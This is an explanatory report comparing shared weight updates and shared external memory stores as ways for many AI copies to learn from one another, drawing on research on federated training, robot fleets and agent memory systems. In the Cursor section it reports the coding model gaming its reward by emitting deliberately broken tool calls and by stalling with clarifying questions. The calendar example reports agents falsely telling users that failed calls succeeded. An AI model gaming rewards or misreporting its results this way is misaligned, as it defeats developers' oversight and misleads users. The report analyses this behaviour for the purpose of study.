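# Shared weight updates and shared external memory as ways for many AI copies to learn from one another

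## Copies of one model and the two places they can keep a shared lesson

The text a large language model writes in response to its input depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Its developer can copy the weights onto as many machines as the budget allows, so many copies of one model can work at the same time, for different people and on different tasks. Increasingly they work as agents, which run in a loop of calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. Each copy runs into problems that the others have not yet met, and there are two main ways to pass on what it learns. The developer can retrain the model on the pooled experience of its copies, or the copies can write lessons into a shared collection that all of them consult while they work.

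### Instances, and what a session leaves behind

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own input and task. A collective is a set of instances that work in parallel and share what they learn. Instances of the same version start out identical because they load the same weights, and answering a request does not change those weights. They diverge mainly because they receive different text, and partly because each next word is chosen with some randomness. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) adds that several deployments can pursue one objective at once.

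One server can run many sessions, so an instance is different from a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favors the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation. The two views differ when a service switches models halfway through a conversation. The engineering notion of an instance is close to the virtual instance, but using it doesn't imply any claim about minds.

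The context is the text available to a model while it answers, including instructions, the user's request, documents, and the results of tool calls. An instance can learn a lot from it. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, distinguish this in-context learning, in which new information affects the output but leaves the weights unchanged, from in-weight learning, which changes the weights. In-context learning lasts only as long as the context does. In the agent service described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session begins with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends. A second instance given the same task an hour later therefore starts from the same point as the first. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a draft standard from the company Mozilla.ai,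 describes how agents everywhere waste computing time rediscovering the same failures.

### Two places for a lesson to persist

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) lists what separate devices that each learn on their own could exchange: data, context, parameters (another word for weights), gradient updates, representations and algorithms. Copies of one model are a simpler case because they start with the same parameters, and their ways of sharing can be sorted by where a lesson is kept after the session that produced it ends. A lesson kept in the parameters is shared through a weight update, in which the developer retrains the common model and gives every instance the new version. The other place is a shared store outside the model, which is addressable, meaning that software can find one entry, by name or by search,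 and change or delete it without touching the rest.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between a model's parameters and the "harness" of software around it. The harness holds memory (information), skills (procedures the model can invoke) and protocols (rules for how it behaves). All three can be kept in a shared store.

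This section classifies a shared lesson by where it is stored, in the weights or in external memory, regardless of how it was learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead writes every kind of learning as a single operator, θₖ = U(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ), where the learner's state after stage k depends on its previous state and on new data Dₖ. The operator may change weights, edit a prompt, write to external memory or attach an adapter, which is a small set of extra trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. This is a sensible way to test methods under one budget, but it leaves out too much for a collective, because the resources needed to distribute a new state to a thousand instances, and those each instance then needs to use it, depend on what kind of state has changed.

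A finer map comes from *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an October paper that sorts agent memory into four substrates, the media in which experience persists:

- Contextual memory is the text currently visible to the model.
- Activation memory is the model's internal state as it computes, in a form only that model can process.
- External addressable memory consists of separate entries in logs, databases, code repositories and the like.
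- Adaptive parametric memory lies in weights or adapters that go on changing with experience after deployment. Weights that training fixed once, before release, do not count.

Memory is classified by where its state physically persists, so a note from a database remains external memory even while it is in a prompt. In this classification, the shared store is external addressable memory, and the shared weight update is adaptive parametric memory. Contextual and activation memory ordinarily serve one session, and a lesson held there reaches other instances only if something copies it out.

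*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) instead divides memory into token-level, parametric and latent classes. *MAPLE* (2026) describes the token-level class as explicit units such as text chunks and structured records. This scheme sorts memory by form, so a sentence in the context of a finished session falls into the same class as the same sentence in a shared database. The four substrates are better for comparing channels because a collective can still use the sentence in the database but has lost the one in the finished session.

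Both channels go through the same four steps.

| Step | Shared weight update | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Records of many attempts, usually with scores or corrections | What an instance observes during a task |
| Write | Training adjusts the weights | An instance, or a program that curates the store, adds or edits an entry |
| Distribute | The operator loads the new version wherever instances run | Every instance with access can open the same collection |
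| Read | No separate act; the lesson takes effect in ordinary computation | The instance looks up the entry, which then takes up room in its context |

*SAIL* (2026) trains agents for scientific work using the basic weight-update steps. It collects trajectories (records of what an agent saw, what it did and how the attempt ended), optimises the model, and synchronises the new weights between training rounds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies these steps to up to 96 robots that share one policy. For external memory, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of writing, managing (the upkeep of stored entries) and reading. The read step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that an entry can persist without ever being retrieved, or be retrieved without helping, and that no agent has learned anything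 in either case.

### One lesson through both channels

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a small calendar service whose interface changes without notice. Agents first list an event's participants in a field named `attendees`, which the service later renames `guests`. The service still accepts calls that use the old name and returns the same confirmation, but it silently drops the unknown field, so the event has no participants. Agents that had used the old version often repeated their earlier call, even when the tool definition in their context listed `guests`, and then told the user that everything had worked.

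Suppose one instance does notice, near the end of its session. It reads the event back after creating it, finds that nobody was invited, tries `guests` and succeeds.

The instance writes an entry of perhaps three lines in the shared store: participants go in `guests`; the service accepts `attendees` and ignores it; check the stored event afterwards. Other instances then depend on retrieval, which searches the store for entries relevant to the current task and places them in the context. Many stores search by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The store keeps a vector for each entry. When a user asks another instance to schedule a security review with two colleagues, the software turns that request into a vector q and ranks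 each entry's vector d by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which equals 1 when the two point the same way and falls towards 0 as their directions diverge. The software then adds the text of the few highest-ranked entries to the context, where the instance has to apply the lesson through in-context learning.

Some stores don't use vectors. Anthropic presents its stores as directories of text files. Agents open the files with their ordinary file tools, and the files stay in sync across the sessions that share them. With Mozilla.ai's *cq*, an agent queries the common store before it starts unfamiliar work, and other agents confirm an entry or flag it as stale. Such systems are well suited to storing tool quirks. For example, in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the lessons that one customer's agents keep between sessions include workarounds for particular file types.

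An instance can share a lesson through the weights without writing anything. The surrounding system saves the trajectory, and the developer trains the model on it together with many others. Training uses gradient descent. A loss function L measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ now stands for the weights alone and η sets the step size.

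Fine-tuning is more training of this kind, done after a model's general training and with a smaller, more specific set of examples. In the calendar case, the examples would be successful calls, and each step would make the model slightly more likely to write `guests` where the participants belong.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt instead of a correct answer to copy. In GRPO, one of the methods that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts produce an event with the right participants and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones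 less likely, with a constraint that limits how far the model moves from a reference version.

The developer then tests the new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and puts it into service. An instance that loads it can write `guests` without searching or having a note in its context. Sessions still running on the old checkpoint don't benefit from the update.

Copies may also learn different things from the two methods. The store entry covers one tool, and a person can read and delete it. Training on the same trajectory might teach the name of the field, the broader habit of reading an event back after creating it, or some of each. Inspecting the weights is unlikely to show which, since training spreads a lesson across a great many of them. Xu and colleagues found that the outdated call persisted in every form of memory they tried, including memory files, retrieved notes and skills,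 so a correct new entry may have to compete with a wrong old one.

### Borderline cases

A system prompt is the block of standing instructions that comes before a conversation. Suppose an operator edits a shared one every day and adds the note about `guests`. Each instance receives the note as context, which vanishes when the session ends, but the master copy stays in a file outside the model and is given to the next instance. By the test of persistence this is a shared store, and Hou and colleagues likewise put system prompts and rule files in the harness. The October paper, however, lists ACE, a method that maintains a playbook of lessons and edits it piece by piece, under contextual memory. A daily prompt is perhaps best seen as a store with a single entry that every instance reads in full. Instances don't have to search it, but each added line takes up room in every session, whether or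 not it is relevant.

An adapter trained on a document belongs with the weights, although it resembles a file in some ways. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the method named Cartridges freezes the main model, trains a small component for each stage (on Wikipedia articles in one test) and attaches that component when the model runs. An operator could store many such components and choose one per task, much as retrieval chooses an entry. But gradient descent produces each component, and nobody can open it and correct one line. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also groups detachable adapters with the weights, provided that experience keeps updating them after deployment. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a system that meets this condition by writing experience into an adapter while the agent is running. That adapter serves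 only its own run unless someone gives it to other instances, in which case it becomes a channel between them.

The saved internal state is harder to classify. As a model processes text, its attention layers (the parts that relate each token, or word fragment, to earlier ones) compute two vectors per token, a key and a value. Servers keep these in a KV cache to avoid repeating the work, and can save the cache to disk. Hou and colleagues count KV caches as external memory, alongside vector stores. The October paper classifies them as activation-level memory even when they are on disk, because only the original model can process them. Its reasoning is more persuasive for a collective, since retraining the weights makes old caches useless and no one can revise a single fact inside one. If the original text survives, a saved cache is a faster way to deliver it and belongs to whichever store holds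 the text. Otherwise, the cache is a third, brittle kind of shared memory.

If a pool of trajectories is used only for later training, no instance consults it at run time, even though it sits outside the model and may be searchable. Collecting it is part of the weight update. Dorovatas and colleagues note that research on continual learning long treated memory this way, as a buffer against forgetting during training and not as part of the working system. The same pool becomes a shared store once instances start to search it, and some systems use their records both ways. Hou and colleagues describe AgentEvolver as updating its parameters by reinforcement learning while also collecting selected trajectories in an experience memory.

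This report compares the two channels on six criteria. Update latency is the time from one copy's experience to when the other copies can act on it. Read overhead is the search, tokens and delay that each consultation requires. Pollution is the build-up of wrong, outdated, duplicate or irrelevant entries. The other three criteria are forgetting, the kinds of lesson each channel carries, and how each channel behaves as the number of copies grows.

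## How an update to the shared weights teaches every copy

A shared weight update averages over the separate experiences of many instances to produce one change to one set of weights. Averaging lets that change work for every copy, but it also makes the update poor at passing on something that only one copy has seen.

### From many attempts to one change

Suppose N instances each finish a task, and the software around them saves the N trajectories. The developer then needs a way to judge the attempts. A program can run tests on code, a person can mark a robot's attempt as a success or a failure, and users give some evidence of quality when they keep an edit or complain about it. The developer can use these judgements to select good attempts as target text for fine-tuning, or turn them into rewards for reinforcement learning.

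Either way, each attempt yields a gradient. In its simplest form this is

gᵢ = −Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(τᵢ)

Here π_θ(τᵢ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes the actions in trajectory τᵢ. The advantage Aᵢ is the attempt's distance above or below its group's average score, as in the GRPO example. (For pure imitation, Aᵢ is 1 for the attempts worth copying and 0 for the others.) The training program averages the N gradients and moves the weights once:

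g = (1/N) Σ gᵢ, then θ ← θ − ηg

If three attempts give gradients of −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3 for a single weight, the average is −0.4, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.04. A training run does this for billions of weights at once, over many batches of attempts. Because the gradient of an average loss equals the average of the gradients, spreading the attempts over a thousand machines gives the same step as processing them all on one.

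Once the new checkpoint passes its tests, every copy that loads it receives the whole change, even a copy whose own attempt would have moved the weights in the opposite direction.

### Why the copies need a common starting point

Averaging combines weights by position, the millionth in one model with the millionth in another. The models therefore need the same architecture for their positions to correspond. That isn't enough, though, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with their internal units arranged differently, so a given position does different jobs in the two networks.

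McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, tested this with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained each network on its own 600 images and averaged the two sets of weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full set of images than either network did.

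Copies of one checkpoint have identical weights, and the claim that digital copies can share trillions of bits at once depends on this. The weights diverge as the copies train separately, so methods that average weights periodically return the copies to a common version.

### What the copies can send

In data-parallel training, the usual method for large models, each machine computes a gradient on its own share of the data and the machines average their gradients at every step. They need fast links, and one slow machine holds up the rest. Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues designed for phones, puts longer stretches of local training between exchanges. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices, and each device k trains on its own nₖ examples. With n examples in all, the server then forms

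w_new = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

so that a device with more data counts for more. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging a gradient at every step. The raw data stays on the phone, although the gradient of a simple word-count model can still reveal which words its user typed.

DiLoCo brings the same idea to language models. Each worker m trains alone for H steps and then reports how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ. A second, outer optimiser treats the average of these differences as a gradient. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that eight workers did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. The workers still had to wait for one another at each exchange. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the wait by having a central program merge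 the changes from whichever groups of machines are ready and leave out any that have failed. The resulting models matched data-parallel ones at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight such groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, against 58% for data-parallel training that can continue with fewer machines after failures.

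Distance is not much of an obstacle either. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These language-model experiments show that developers can merge weight changes with modest bandwidth. But they all use prepared training data, so they leave open whether a lesson from deployment is preserved when the changes are merged.

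Copies that run in a data centre can more simply send the trajectories themselves to one central trainer, which computes all the gradients. This takes more storage, but the developer can score a stored trajectory again, filter it out, give it more weight, or use it to train a later version. A gradient is harder to reuse because it is computed for one particular set of weights and becomes less useful as those weights change.

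A third arrangement has no common model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes SAPO, a method in which each model trains itself and publishes its rollouts, which are its attempts written as plain text, along with the question and the correct answer. A model that borrows a rollout computes how likely it would have been to write that text, then updates its weights as if it had written it, even if that likelihood is very low. Because the rollouts are plain text, the models can have different architectures.

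Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 rounds on puzzles that a program can check. Each copy trained on eight sets of rollouts per round, one set per question. The copies earned a total reward of 562 without sharing, 854 when two of the eight sets came from other copies, 1,093 with four (a 94% gain over no sharing), and 946 with six. Heavy borrowing also made performance fluctuate. The researchers attributed this to good models learning from worse ones' answers and to a shared pool with too few fresh contributions. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing, because the borrowing copies could discard uninformative rollouts from a large pool and the isolated ones could not. In an open trial on thousands of volunteers' machines, without that filtering, the same small model still benefited from sharing,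 but a stronger one, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well alone.

SAPO has two major drawbacks for a collective that starts as copies of one model. Each copy has to run its own training, and the copies end up with different weights, so the operator no longer has one version to test and deploy.

Agents can also exchange isolated pieces of weights. In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023), every agent has the same random network, which never changes. For each task, an agent learns a mask, which gives every weight a score. Weights with positive scores stay on, and the rest are switched off. When an agent encounters a task, it queries the others for their performance on it. Those that perform at least 10% better reply, and the agent fetches the best performer's mask. On simple simulated tasks, a group of *n*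 agents learned close to *n* times as fast as a lone agent.

Since each task has its own mask, learning one task doesn't damage another. But sharing masks is only partly like updating shared weights, because a lesson reaches only the agents that request it, using a task label that both sides recognise. In that respect, a library of masks is closer to a shared external memory whose entries are weights.

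### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, centrally on users' interactions with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions, distils them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new checkpoint several times a day.

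Cursor also trains in simulated coding environments, which is the usual approach. It adds real sessions because a simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully but not the person giving the instructions.

Fast updates also help keep the training data on-policy, meaning that it consists of trajectories the current model would produce. The average of the gradients gᵢ points in the right direction only with such data. Trajectories from an older version contain too many actions that the current model has stopped taking and too few of its new ones. Jackson and colleagues write that a five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, and that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even on-policy data gives a noisy signal, since a user may delete a good edit after a change of plan. Progress shows only in large batches, where such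 accidents mostly cancel out.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish sample sizes or margins of error. The changes are modest, as one would expect for a product already in heavy use, and they measure the whole loop over an unstated number of cycles rather than the effect of any one update.

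The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend:

- Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided the penalty. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not count against it. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and left alone, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor changed the reward function.

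Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are a greater risk in live training than in simulation but are also harder to get away with, because users want their work done and each hack amounts to a bug report. The second case only partly supports this, because Cursor caught the hack by monitoring, and an individual user may find a clarifying question reasonable. Shared updates make such hacks more serious, since a bad behaviour that raises the reward reaches every user of the next checkpoint, just as a good one does.

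### Fleets of robots

Robots allow a cleaner test than a commercial product, because researchers can keep some machines out of training and check whether those machines improve too. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports such a test on dual-arm robots, with a separate policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) for each of five tasks. People first trained each policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the training used the robots' own actions.

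The hardest test of scale was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. With 96 robots contributing training data, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied none of that data. Across the five tasks, with fleets of 16 to 96 robots, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

Pooling by itself did not produce this. When 16 robots trained on an even sample of everyone's successful attempts, success at packing came out at 64.2%, well below where it had started. The method that worked lets failures decide which successes to study. It takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before a failed attempt ended, and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the passages that most resemble them. Each match raises the priority wᵢ of the actions in that passage, and training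 then samples them with probability

P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

A failure on one robot can thus direct training towards another robot's success. With the same 16 robots, this brought the result to 86.7%.

Fleet size mattered too. With eight robots, the policy became worse than before at packing and at assembling a stool, perhaps because the robots' successes didn't cover enough of the situations in which the policy failed. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of more data. With 16 robots, sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7%, compared with 75.0% at every 100 steps and 80.0% at every 1,500, so more frequent updates were not always better.

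A large fleet also needs a trainer that can update the weights without waiting for every robot. In one run of just under eight hours, the 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts, although a robot broke down every 22 minutes on average. The researchers replayed the day's records and found that the fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts if every robot had to finish one before each update.

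Each of these policies handles one task on one type of robot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea, on a fleet of 16 robots. All the attempts went into one pool, including human interventions where a robot needed them, and about 60 robot-hours of experience brought the average score to 0.95. On the four longest tasks, the fleet's own experience raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91. Training kept using the earlier data alongside the new, a common guard against forgetting.

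### Why one rare event teaches so little

The lessons in these examples came up repeatedly. The calendar service that silently renamed `attendees` to `guests` is a different case if only one instance has noticed the change.

Consider the direction in which the weights would have to move to encode that lesson. Suppose that k of the N trajectories in a batch push that way by an amount u, and that the rest push along the same direction at random, with a typical size σ. The average then contains a signal of ku/N and noise of about σ/√N, which gives a ratio of

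ku / (σ√N)

Suppose u equals σ. If one trajectory in a hundred carries the lesson, the ratio is 1 in a batch of 10,000 and 10 in a batch of a million. If only one trajectory in the whole batch carries it, the ratio is 0.01 in the smaller batch and 0.001 in the larger. Pooling more experience therefore raises the ratio for a lesson that keeps recurring but lowers it for one that appears only once.

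Real trajectories may be worse than random, because a reward based on the calendar service's misleading confirmation would score every outdated call as a success, and the average would strengthen `attendees`. In group-based methods such as GRPO, a group may also contain no successes when success is rare. If all eight attempts at a task fail, each scores the group average, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

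Long tasks dilute a lesson in another way, because a single reward at the end covers everything the agent did. Cursor notes in its account of Composer 2.5 that one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely changes that reward. Precautions against bad data can dilute a lesson further. In the stage where people corrected the robots, the fleet researchers found that 5 to 10% of the samples in a batch had unusually high losses, and they limited the influence of those samples. That is sensible when the samples are mistakes, but a true and surprising lesson also has a high loss when it first appears, so the same limit can weaken it.

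A model that trains on a single sentence stating a fact usually learns to continue that sentence, but may not be able to use the fact to answer a question framed differently. Paraphrasing the sentence helps more than repeating it. To teach the new field name, a developer would therefore do better to write many examples: different requests that need it, questions about the interface, and old calls with their corrections.

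Developers can work around the averaging if they know what to look for. Giving a passage more weight, as the robot fleet did, has the same effect as raising k. A single expected score can hide a rare but repeatable success among many failures, so Wang and colleagues had their system learn the whole spread of likely scores for each situation and train towards the upper part of it. Cursor's method for Composer 2.5 is the most direct. At the turn where the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model without the hint towards those new probabilities, for that turn alone. This recovers a lesson that the final reward would have obscured, but a person or program first has to find the mistake and write down the correction,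 which is already a note that every copy could read.

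## How a shared store passes experience between running copies

A shared store can pass on a lesson that only one copy has learned, because it doesn't average that lesson with the other copies' experience. How well the store works depends on what its entries contain and which entries enter the context of a copy that uses it.

### Writing, managing and reading

An agent with a store chooses each action as

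a = L(q, M, o)

where L is the model, q the task, o what the agent currently observes and M the text it has retrieved. Learning changes M and leaves L alone.

Spark, a memory service that many agents can share, has a fairly complete version of the cycle. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes how an agent can search the store, create an entry, add to an entry it has found, or report whether an entry helped. Each entry has a title, a lesson and a query, phrased as the question a future agent would ask in the middle of a task. Searches match mainly against that query. Other programs reject malicious or low-value contributions and merge each restatement into the entry it repeats, as extra evidence. They also prune old entries, reconcile conflicting ones and derive new ones from groups of related lessons. The agents' reports on what helped affect the ranking of later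 search results.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) manages its store much more simply, by just appending new entries to the old ones. Its software also searches the store and puts the most similar entries into the agent's instructions, whereas an agent using Spark decides for itself when to search.

Systems usually write to the store only after the task is over and the result is known. In their experiments, Tablan and colleagues let the agent call the writing tool during a conversation but discarded whatever it wrote, so that a confident mistake could not enter the store. The choice of what to write matters too. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares models playing the video game Pokémon Red. Over 10,000 steps, the old Claude Sonnet 3.7 saved 413 files on battles, items and characters, many of them soon out of date, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5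 kept nine files of strategy, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so its better notes can explain only part of the difference.

### From a log to a skill

The same experience can enter a store in several forms. For the renamed calendar field, they might look like this:

| Form | What the store would hold |
|---|---|
| Log | Time-stamped calls and replies: an event created with `attendees`, a confirmation, a lookup that shows no participants, a second call with `guests` |
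| Trajectory | The same calls in order, with the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the outcome |
| Written insight | When you create an event, put participants in `guests`; the service accepts `attendees` and ignores it |
| Workflow | To invite {people} to {event}: create the event with `guests`, read it back, compare its participants with {people} |
| Executable skill | A function `invite(event, people)` that makes the call, reads the event back and raises an error if anyone is missing |

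The lower rows are easier to reuse because someone has already worked out what mattered, but they leave more out. If the service renames the field again, the function will raise an error, but only the log and the trajectory show how the first instance found the problem.

Two early systems established the last two forms. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had an agent in the game Minecraft save each program that worked and look it up later by a description of what it did. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) extracted workflows from successful attempts at tasks on websites and replaced details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product.

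ReasoningBank added lessons from failure. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system writes several insights from it, as strategies after a success or warnings after a failure. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. On its shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both. The gain from adding failures was about six tasks out of fewer than 200, which is weak evidence by itself. Adding failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory instead lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because a workflow copied from a failed attempt leads the agent to repeat the failure, while a written insight can state what to avoid. Anthropic also found that Claude gained less from memory when instructed to record only its failures.

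The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, raising its accuracy to 90% made little difference to the agent's success, so this kind of store can apparently tolerate a fair number of misjudged attempts, at least on these tasks.

### Retrieving the next few steps from another agent

In all of these systems, an agent's experience was stored for its own later use. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository shared by a whole population of agents. The name is a psychology term for the way a group spreads knowledge among its members and keeps track of where to find it. Agents built on 35 to 37 different models produced trajectories, and 34 consumer agents retrieved them. The researchers built one repository for WebArena and another for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

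An agent halfway through a task mostly needs to know what to do next, so the system stores short pieces of trajectories instead of whole ones. For every step t of a successful attempt, it saves a key, which the search compares with the reader's situation, and a value, which the reader receives:

key = f(x, τₜ₋₅, …, τₜ₋₁, oₜ)

value = (τₜ, …, τₜ₊₄)

Here f is an embedding model, x is the task description, oₜ is the observation at step t, and each τ is one past step, made up of an observation and the action that followed it. A consumer builds its query in the same way, from its own task, its last five steps and its current observation. The search finds a moment when another agent was in a similar position, and the value contains the five steps that agent took from there. In the calendar case, an instance that has just received a confirmation would match the moment when its predecessor received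 one, and the retrieved steps would begin with reading the event back.

A similar situation may still offer useless guidance. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, on what each piece contributes to the outcome. An agent first attempted a training task without retrieval and scored s_base. The software returned to a random point in that attempt, gave the agent one retrieved piece, let it finish, and recorded the new score s_piece. The label for that piece is its marginal utility:

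ℓ = s_piece − s_base

Each attempt scored 0 or 1, so a piece that turned failure into success got +1, one that turned success into failure got −1, and one that changed nothing got 0. The reranker learns to predict this score from 44 features, including the producer's scores on public benchmarks and the consumer's identity. During a task, a planning model decides at each step whether to search. If it does, the embedding search proposes 20 pieces, and the reranker selects one.

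| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Similarity search only | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| With the reranker that did best on ALFWorld | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| With the reranker that did best on WebArena | 58.6% | 11.0 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

The ALFWorld gain is large, and more than half of it comes from the reranker. On WebArena, the gain is only two more tasks out of 88, and it disappeared with a third reranker. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers had 3,550 labelled examples for ALFWorld and only 290 for WebArena. They also suggest that WebArena tasks are longer and an early mistake does more damage. For single consumer agents, where they measured token use, retrieval cut the tokens per successful attempt by 11 to 34%, even though the retrieved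 text itself takes up tokens.

Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each repository. On ALFWorld, success rose and the number of steps fell with every increase. On WebArena, the number of steps also fell with every increase, but success dipped at 50% of the repository and recovered to 20.9% at 100%. The researchers guess that a middle-sized repository contains many plausible but unhelpful pieces and too few good matches.

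Consumers gained from producers weaker than themselves as well as from stronger ones, and the difference in ability had no significant effect on the benefit. Variety seems to have mattered more. Three producers supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld repository, yet 31.8% of the pieces consumers retrieved came from the other 31. Copies of one model would probably produce a narrower range of solutions than 34 different models do, so they might gain less than these figures suggest.

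### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Kim and colleagues filled their repositories in advance from training tasks. *Learning on the Job* tests whether an agent with fixed weights can fill a store from the feedback it gets during ordinary work. Its researchers work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the product they tested, but they have released the data and test software.

The benchmark consists of 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. A program checks whether the agent has left the bank's database in the right state. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents. It went through all the tasks four times, and the memory conditions started with an empty store. In the "experience" condition, the agent was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson from that. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct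 sequence of actions after a failure. Each lesson was a rule for what to do in a certain situation.

With the open-weights model Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instruction. Of the 84 tasks that the model never solved without memory, it solved five with experience and 22 with instruction. Experience was more reliable, however. After solving a task once, the agent solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with experience and 65% with instruction. Experience mostly helped the agent repeat solutions it had already found by itself, while instruction helped it solve harder tasks, but less consistently. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with instruction. The researchers did not test it with experience because of the cost.

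Lessons from one task hardly helped with others. By the end of the first round, the store held rules from most of the other tasks, but first-round success was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The improvement came from meeting the same situation again with a customer who worded it differently. This kind of learning is narrow but common in a large collective, where another instance may well have dealt with the same problem already.

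### Stores and dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic offers shared stores commercially in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. A store belongs to one workspace and can hold 2,000 files of up to 100 kB each, or roughly 50 million tokens. Anthropic advises developers to keep many small files instead of a few large ones. Developers can attach a store only when a session starts.

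Sessions can read and write by default, but the developer can restrict them to reading. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organisation alongside stores for individual users that agents can change. This way, one misled instance can't alter the organisation's store, which all the others read, but somebody else has to move useful lessons into it. A log records which agent and session made each change, and developers can go back to an earlier version.

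Agents write these notes one session at a time, without seeing what the others are learning. Dreaming, a process Anthropic offers as a research preview, works across sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, it reads a store together with the transcripts of past sessions and produces a new, reorganised store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest values and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. It never changes the original store, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. Developers can also let the changes take effect automatically instead of checking every revision.

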